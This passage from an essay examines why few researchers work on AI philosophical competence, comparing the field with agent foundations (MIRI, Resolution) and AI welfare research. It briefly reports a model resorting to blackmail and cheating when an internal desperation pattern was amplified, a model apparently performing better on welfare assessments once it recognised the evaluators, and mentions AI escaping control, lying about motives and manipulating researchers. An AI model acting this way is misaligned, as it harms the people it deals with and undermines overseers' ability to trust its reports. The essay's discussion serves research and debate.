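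The plan's weakness is that two constitutions can do equally well on every question whose answer can be checked. If the two systems described earlier, one guided by intuitions about cases and the other by simple principles, both follow the measurements wherever there are any, they will make identical forecasts but could still disagree about most of ethics. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the right way to reason about unverifiable questions may differ from what works on verifiable ones, or may depend on starting with the right intuitions, but thinks the plan gets about as close as people can.

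Carlsmith thinks people can make real progress now using a range of methods he proposes. Developers could train models on the best human examples, especially of people applying a principle to a new situation in real life, since academic papers mostly contain theoretical argument. They could also have experts evaluate reasoning that no human could have produced, use AI systems to help with evaluation, and observe what models do when allowed to reflect on their own principles in a safely contained setting.

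In a comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai said the essay underemphasised the difficulties. Human evaluations seem unsafe to him once a superhuman system is optimising against them. AI-assisted evaluation has looked underwhelming in public reports so far, and a model could seem philosophically competent without having learned every important part of the skill. He also thinks much human philosophy must be wrong, because people disagree so much. Developers would seemingly have to impose their own tradition on everyone else, or have AI systems reproduce all the traditions or some compromise between them, and he finds none of these options acceptable.

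### Overconfidence

Dai added another explanation in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, published on 24 July 2026. He thinks people are much surer of their philosophical and strategic competence than they should be, "despite overwhelming evidence". His examples are FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism before it collapsed in 2022, and the early Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hoped to build Friendly AI itself. He says both tried to do as much good as possible while assuming they were good at philosophy and strategy.

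Overconfidence could explain some of the neglect. A researcher who trusts her own philosophical judgement will see little need for a theory of good judgement, and she may expect to notice if an AI system goes wrong. Since her confidence is mistaken, she would be undervaluing metaphilosophy.

One commenter found the evidence weak. To them, FTX looked like fraud combined with bad incentives, which doesn't require any philosophical error. A general claim about humans also hides differences in competence, and the commenter thought some people had settled enough of the philosophy to get on with building things.

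Researchers could test the claim without knowing any philosophical answers. In the PhilPapers survey, philosophers favoured two boxes over one in Newcomb's problem by 39 percent to 31. At most one camp is right, so at most 56 percent of those who chose a side are right (39/70). If that group were 80 percent confident on average, it would be overconfident by at least 24 percentage points. The survey asked which answer people accept or lean towards, but not how confident they are. A follow-up question about confidence could settle the matter. The commenter's point would still stand for individuals. Some of those who were 80 percent confident might have excellent reasons, though their confidence wouldn't distinguish them from the rest.

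Dai has suggested that alignment researchers borrow a rule from cryptography. Programmers are free to invent ciphers, but they shouldn't protect anything important with one until other experts have tried hard to break it. Similarly, a researcher can develop a theory of what values are, but shouldn't build a highly consequential system on it without extensive review. Someone in another online discussion went further, arguing that perhaps the world needs less philosophy, because intellectuals have often been the most fervent supporters of communism and other grand systems. That history is a reason to be wary of people who act on philosophical theories, as Dai would presumably agree, but it is a weaker reason to avoid studying how much confidence such theories deserve.

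### Worth little now, or worth little ever

If AI systems become philosophically competent simply by becoming more generally intelligent, special work on that competence has little value now or later. If survival has to come first, the work has low value only until the emergency passes. The confidence someone needs in either claim to justify staying away from the work depends on how neglected it is.

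Suppose a good future requires that people keep control of AI, with probability *s*, and that they or their AI systems then get the important philosophy right, with probability *g*. The chance of a good future is *s* × *g*. A safety researcher removes a small fraction *f* of the remaining chance of losing control, which adds *f* (1 − *s*) *g*. A metaphilosopher removes a fraction of the remaining chance of philosophical failure. If that fraction is 90 times as large, as in the earlier comparison between a field of 5 and a field of 500, she adds 90 *f* (1 − *g*) *s*. Dividing the second by the first gives her advantage:

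90 × *s*/(1 − *s*) ÷ *g*/(1 − *g*)

| Chance of keeping control (*s*) | Chance that the philosophy then goes well anyway (*g*) | Metaphilosopher's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90 times |
| 20% | 50% | 23 times |
| 5% | 50% | 5 times |
| 50% | 90% | 10 times |
| 20% | 90% | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 99% | 0.9 times |

Pessimism about survival has to be extreme to cancel the advantage by itself. With *g* at 50 percent, *s* would have to fall to about 1 percent. Someone in Person B's position who was 90 percent sure that the philosophy would get done without her, and who put the chance of survival at 50 percent, should still find the work ten times as valuable as joining the large field. If she were 99 percent sure, she should not take it up. But moderate doubts multiply, so a 20 percent chance of survival combined with 90 percent confidence that the philosophy would get done anyway leaves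 an advantage of only 2.5, which the earlier doubts about feedback and tractability could easily remove.

Parts of metaphilosophy can wait, but the calculation treats it as a single task that people do now or not at all. Carlsmith would first build AI systems that don't go rogue and then use them to help with the harder philosophy. Killing people, escaping human control and lying about one's motives are wrong on almost any view, so developers don't need sophisticated philosophy to train against them. He also points out that people often get philosophical questions wrong without disaster. A mistake is an existential danger only if it sends civilisation down the wrong path more or less permanently. Policy on settling space, for instance, might wait until better AI systems can help with it.

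He thinks work on manipulation can't wait, because researchers will be talking to systems capable of it while they do all the other work. A reader objected that a world where researchers face this problem is already absurdly dangerous. That may be a good argument for not building such systems, but if companies build them anyway, someone will need to explain better how persuasion differs from manipulation. An informed person who accepted Carlsmith's order could therefore postpone the grand theory and start working on manipulation today.

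People who wait also need a way to tell when to stop waiting. Dai fears that AI systems will become more competent than humans in most areas while their philosophy remains behind or distorted, and that by then it will be too late to pause. He later saw one narrow way to avoid this, which is for the systems to realise that they are bad at philosophy and understand the strategic implications. He expects them to lack this insight by default too, but thinks that lack may be somewhat easier to fix than the incompetence itself. Developers could begin by testing existing models. After a model gives confident advice on a disputed question, they could ask it how philosophers divide on that question and check whether it becomes less confident.

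## Comparison with agent foundations and AI welfare research

Several of these explanations, such as the lack of experiments and the disagreement among philosophers, should also keep people out of other fields with the same problems if they are correct. The closest examples are agent foundations and AI welfare research. Researchers in agent foundations have few experiments and have been slow to produce results that outsiders can appreciate. AI welfare research depends partly on unsettled questions about consciousness. Agent foundations lost its main employer in 2024 and gained another in 2026. Over the same period, AI welfare research, which had a few dozen people and hardly any dedicated funding, gained regular grants and paid posts.

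### Agent foundations at MIRI

Agent foundations developed at one organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI says it spent roughly 2006 to 2012 trying to build communities concerned with existential risk and good reasoning, and turned to agent foundations in 2013. Its researchers asked, for example, how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself.

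Agent foundations researchers could check some of their work. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Extending the idea behind the Dutch book, they imagined traders who bet on the claims, and required that no trader with limited computing power could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Mathematicians can check the proof that the method meets this requirement, but the proof doesn't settle the philosophical question of whether the requirement captures good reasoning. Agent foundations therefore has better feedback than metaphilosophy, but only once somebody has chosen the definitions.

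MIRI lost confidence in this research gradually. It moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy research in 2017. MIRI (2024) dates the start of its retreat from alignment research as a whole to late 2020 and 2021, and its turn towards public awareness and governance to 2023. The agent foundations team continued until the end of June 2024, seven years after it stopped being the main priority, and few grants last that long.

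In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) explained that AI was advancing quickly and that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, increasingly doubted that this kind of work would yield significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, but decided against both.

They still called some of the team's work "stellar". In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee giving a personal opinion described the team as "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. Nobody at MIRI seems to have claimed that the team produced nothing, though former employers and colleagues tend to be kind. MIRI hadn't run out of money either. It had reserves for about two years, according to an automatic summary of its update at the end of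 2024.

If Soares and Yudkowsky were right about the timing, an informed person who cared only about impact might also have stopped funding the work. But a commenter on MIRI's newsletter saw a tension in its new strategy of campaigning for a halt to advanced AI. The point of a halt is to use the extra time for something, so the commenter asked why MIRI wouldn't support research on the problems that people would need to solve.

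Suppose a theory needs 15 more years of work, superintelligence is five years away, and there is a 10 percent chance that governments will halt AI for ten years just before it arrives. If the halt happens, researchers who start now will finish in time, but those who wait for it will be five years short. Short timelines make the work a tenth as valuable as it would be if the halt were certain. This is a large reduction, but it may not cancel the advantage of working in a very small field. The same reasoning applies to metaphilosophy, since Dai also hopes for a long pause.

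### Where the researchers went

Garrabrant and others planned to continue as independent researchers. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski wrote that he had been out of a job for just over a month and had not yet secured funding. Dealing with the decision about the team and then applying for jobs and grants had taken much of his research time that year, but he still went back to thinking about the problems.

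If McAleese's figures are right, the closure eliminated more than half of the agent foundations positions on his list. Technical AI safety as a whole doubled in size between 2022 and 2025, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Agent foundations research declined more slowly than the number of positions, because people like Demski continued their work without one.

In June 2026, researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and the alignment theory group Timaeus founded a nonprofit called Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*), which they soon renamed Resolution. In its launch announcement, Resolution said that no large AI alignment organisation focused on theory, and that it aimed to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It listed agent foundations as one of many research areas.

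Coefficient Giving then awarded Resolution $160 million, which the funder's chief executive called its biggest technical safety grant yet, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is guaranteed and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation.

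Five people, including Garrabrant and Demski, now form an agent foundations team at Resolution. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they will continue in the spirit of the MIRI team, with projects on concepts, trust and legitimacy, and the foundations of game theory. He lists updateless decision theory, which Dai inspired, among the achievements of the tradition they want to build on.

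Resolution doesn't appear to have published how much of its money will go to this team. If Resolution reached its target size and divided the guaranteed sum equally among its staff, five people would account for $7 million to $14 million, more than the $5 million needed for the five metaphilosophy posts imagined earlier. But Coefficient Giving was funding a broad portfolio, so the grant doesn't mean that Coefficient Giving has changed its mind about the tractability of research on agency.

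Resolution's case for theory relies on proof, a kind of check that metaphilosophers lack. Resolution hopes to have AI systems do much of the research, and thinks proofs are much better than experiments at distinguishing real progress from apparent progress. It also concedes that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. Much of agent foundations consists of choosing definitions, and Gillen isn't sure how much AI will speed up his team's work.

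Gillen agrees with MIRI's leaders about the timing. He thinks this research, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that delaying superintelligence is generally a higher priority. He does the research anyway because he sees value in slowly building up the knowledge that alignment will need. People who share this gloomy forecast can evidently make opposite decisions, so the forecast alone doesn't explain why nearly everyone avoids metaphilosophy.

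### How AI welfare grew

In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said publicly that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Few experts agreed. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding the moral status of digital minds* reports that in a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 82 percent rejected or leaned against consciousness in the AI systems of the time, but nearly 40 percent were inclined to expect it in some future systems, while 27 percent weren't. In 2023 a group of 19 researchers assessed AI systems using several scientific theories of consciousness and concluded that no current system was conscious. However, they saw no obvious technical barrier to building systems with the features that those theories associate with consciousness.

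As of early 2024, 80,000 Hours knew of "maybe only a few dozen people" working on the most important questions about the moral status of AI, and knew of little dedicated funding. It added that many academic fields study related issues, so the count depends on how the field is defined, as it does in metaphilosophy.

Later that year a group of philosophers and AI researchers published the report *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*. They argued that there was a realistic possibility that some AI systems would soon be conscious or matter morally for other reasons, and that companies should begin to assess their systems and prepare policies. They didn't claim to know whether any system was conscious. Anthropic, which had supported the report, hired one of the contributors, Kyle Fish, as an AI welfare researcher, apparently the first such post at a large AI company.

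AI welfare research gained more support in 2025. The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025* lists a "bail button" that lets a model leave distressing conversations, and an outside assessment of an Anthropic model by Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies AI welfare. Anthropic also ran a fellowship programme on the subject. The philanthropic organisations Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund formed the Digital Sentience Consortium, which issued the first large funding call for research on AI consciousness and moral status. According to *Digital Minds in 2025*, the call included fellowships for people moving into the field full-time, which hardly anyone has offered for metaphilosophy.

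The newsletter's second issue, *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution*, reports that by early 2026 the field had gained two more organisations, Reciprocal Research and Cambridge Digital Minds, and several mentoring programmes. Longview opened another funding round that year, and about 80 people attended a summit at New York University on the minds and moral status of nonhumans, according to a later issue, *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*. The newsletter's editors work in the field and want it to grow, but the grants and organisations are easy enough to verify.

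The early 2024 headcount seems to be the most recent, and there seems to be no published total of funders' spending. Attendance at events is a poor substitute, since the New York summit also covered animals and many attendees had other jobs. AI welfare research has certainly grown, but it is unclear whether it has doubled or grown fivefold. It is still small, and *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds*, from January 2026, calls it "extremely neglected" relative to AI safety.

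### Growth without agreed answers

Philosophers didn't settle the nature of consciousness during those two years. David Chalmers reviewed the available tests in 2026 and argued that none of them can establish whether an AI system is conscious. So a field can attract money and people without agreed answers or a decisive way to test its central claim. These problems may hold metaphilosophy back, but they can't by themselves explain why so few people work on it.

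This conclusion is about why people stay away from metaphilosophy, not whether they should. Leahy could reply that AI welfare researchers also have no feedback to guide them, and that companies and donors have decided to fund their work anyway.

AI welfare researchers do get feedback from experiments on narrower questions. Anthropic's researchers found 171 patterns inside one of its models that correspond to emotions and influence the model's behavior. The model resorted to blackmail and cheating more often when they strengthened the pattern for desperation, and less often when they strengthened the one for calm. Other researchers can try to repeat this experiment regardless of their views on machine consciousness.

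*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five models in seven settings to see whether they acted considerately towards other AI systems. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most likely to support another agent that expressed distress. The researchers call this regard "apparent" because they can't easily tell whether concern for the other agent caused the behaviour.

Researchers can also combine theories that they can't choose between. The organisation Rethink Priorities developed the Digital Consciousness Model, which scores a system on more than 200 indicators from 13 competing theories. Language models scored far below humans and well above a 1960s chatbot. Combining theories in this way resembles the earlier proposal to rely on many models of philosophical reasoning at once. Dai's objection applies here too, since all 13 theories could be wrong about machines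 in the same way.

A measurable proxy can also mislead. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that one Anthropic model seemed markedly happier, in measurements of its internal states, once it realised the welfare team was asking the questions. He took this as further evidence that models learn to do well on welfare assessments. A test of philosophical reasoning could go wrong in the same way if developers trained models on it, and researchers who used it might attract funding while learning little.

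### What AI welfare had that metaphilosophy lacks

AI welfare had several advantages that might account for its growth. Agent foundations had some of them too.

| | Metaphilosophy | Agent foundations | AI welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public sympathy | Very little | Very little | Some, with strong opposition |
| Product decisions to influence | Some, rarely pursued | None obvious | Several |
| Measurable results | A few tests, mostly proposals | Proofs | Experiments on models |
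| Advocates who could pay salaries | Almost none | MIRI until 2024, Resolution from 2026 | Anthropic and several funders |

The most obvious difference is that AI welfare attracts more public sympathy than metaphilosophy, because people can imagine a chatbot suffering. In a 2023 survey that 80,000 Hours cites, 18 percent of Americans thought current AI systems were sentient. About 62 percent of all respondents expected the welfare of AI systems to become an important social issue within 20 years (81 percent of the 76 percent who thought AI sentience possible or weren't sure).

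But the sympathy came before the growth. Lemoine's claims and the survey date from 2022 and 2023, and in early 2024 the field still had only a few dozen people and little money. Sympathy may have made the later growth possible, or had a delayed effect, but it wasn't enough on its own. Agent foundations supported a team for more than a decade with almost no such sympathy.

Public interest also brought powerful opponents. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026), the chief executive of Microsoft AI, calls AI systems "internally hollow" and argues that training them to think they might be conscious will make them much harder to control. Metaphilosophy has never provoked an attack like this, partly because so few people have heard of it.

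AI welfare researchers could also recommend actions to companies. Anthropic let a model leave abusive conversations without needing a theory of consciousness. *Is AI conscious?* (2026), a news report based on the BBC's coverage, said in October 2026 that the company also planned to prohibit users from repeatedly treating its AI cruelly. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who supports AI welfare, thinks the chance that AI systems are conscious is low but not zero, and that such small precautions have few downsides. Because the downsides are so small, someone who puts the chance at 1 percent can agree on the precautions with someone who puts it at 20 percent.

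The neuroscientist Erik Hoel hopes to avoid the question in another way. Astral Codex Ten's *Anima, Bicameral* describes his plan to build AI systems that would be unconscious according to almost every theory of consciousness, so engineers wouldn't have to know which theory is right. One idea is to make the systems more like a lookup table, a list of stored answers that hardly anyone believes could feel anything. The author finds the plans sketchy and full of obstacles, yet the project stood out in a recent grant round.

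Metaphilosophers could make similar recommendations. For example, a company could cheaply have its model warn users when their plans depend on a disputed philosophical claim. Researchers in both fields would even give the same warning in the brain-copying case, since 80,000 Hours mentions the danger that people will replace themselves with digital copies that aren't conscious. But Dai has mostly asked for a much fuller account of philosophical reasoning, which companies don't need in order to release their products.

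The clearest difference is that advocates of agent foundations and AI welfare research could pay for work in those fields, while Dai has argued for metaphilosophy without an organisation or grant programme of his own. Soares and Yudkowsky ran an institute and could hire people to do the research they believed in, Anthropic could create a post for Fish, and Longview could offer fellowships. Paid posts exist almost by definition because someone with money chose to create them, but agent foundations suggests that such a person can sustain a small theoretical field without public sympathy or a product to influence.

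This arrangement is fragile. Soares and Yudkowsky believed in agent foundations enough to build a team, but most of the positions disappeared when they changed their minds. Money and committed advocates were therefore not enough to protect the field. A metaphilosophy institute with one enthusiastic donor might have ended the same way, especially if the donor came to expect superintelligence within a few years.

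### How far two cases can take us

With only two cases, we can rule out some simple explanations but can't identify the right one. AI welfare had all four advantages in the table, and any one or any combination of them might have been decisive, which leaves 15 possibilities. Agent foundations helps a little because it had proofs and a committed employer but no public following. However, it never grew large, so we can't learn from it what a field needs to grow beyond a couple of dozen people.

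The two histories also aren't independent, because both fields draw on the same community and partly on the same donors. The Digital Minds Newsletter reported at the end of 2025 that Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of Coefficient Giving's spending, appeared to have become open to supporting work on digital minds. Resolution says that overall funding for AI safety is increasing. Some of the growth in 2026 may reflect richer funders more than anything about the fields themselves, although metaphilosophy doesn't seem to have benefited much.

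These two fields are also easy to compare because they became big enough for people to write about. Other fields may have had a willing employer and measurable results but never attracted a second researcher, and nobody keeps a list of them. If there were many such fields, the advantages in the table would matter less than they seem to.

An experiment could separate some of the causes. The five posts suggested earlier would add funding but leave the subject as abstract as before. An AI company could instead ask a philosopher it already employs to decide how its models should handle disputed questions, and to publish the reasoning. If outside researchers then began to work on the problem without new funding, this would suggest that the lack of a practical decision to influence had deterred them more than the lack of money.
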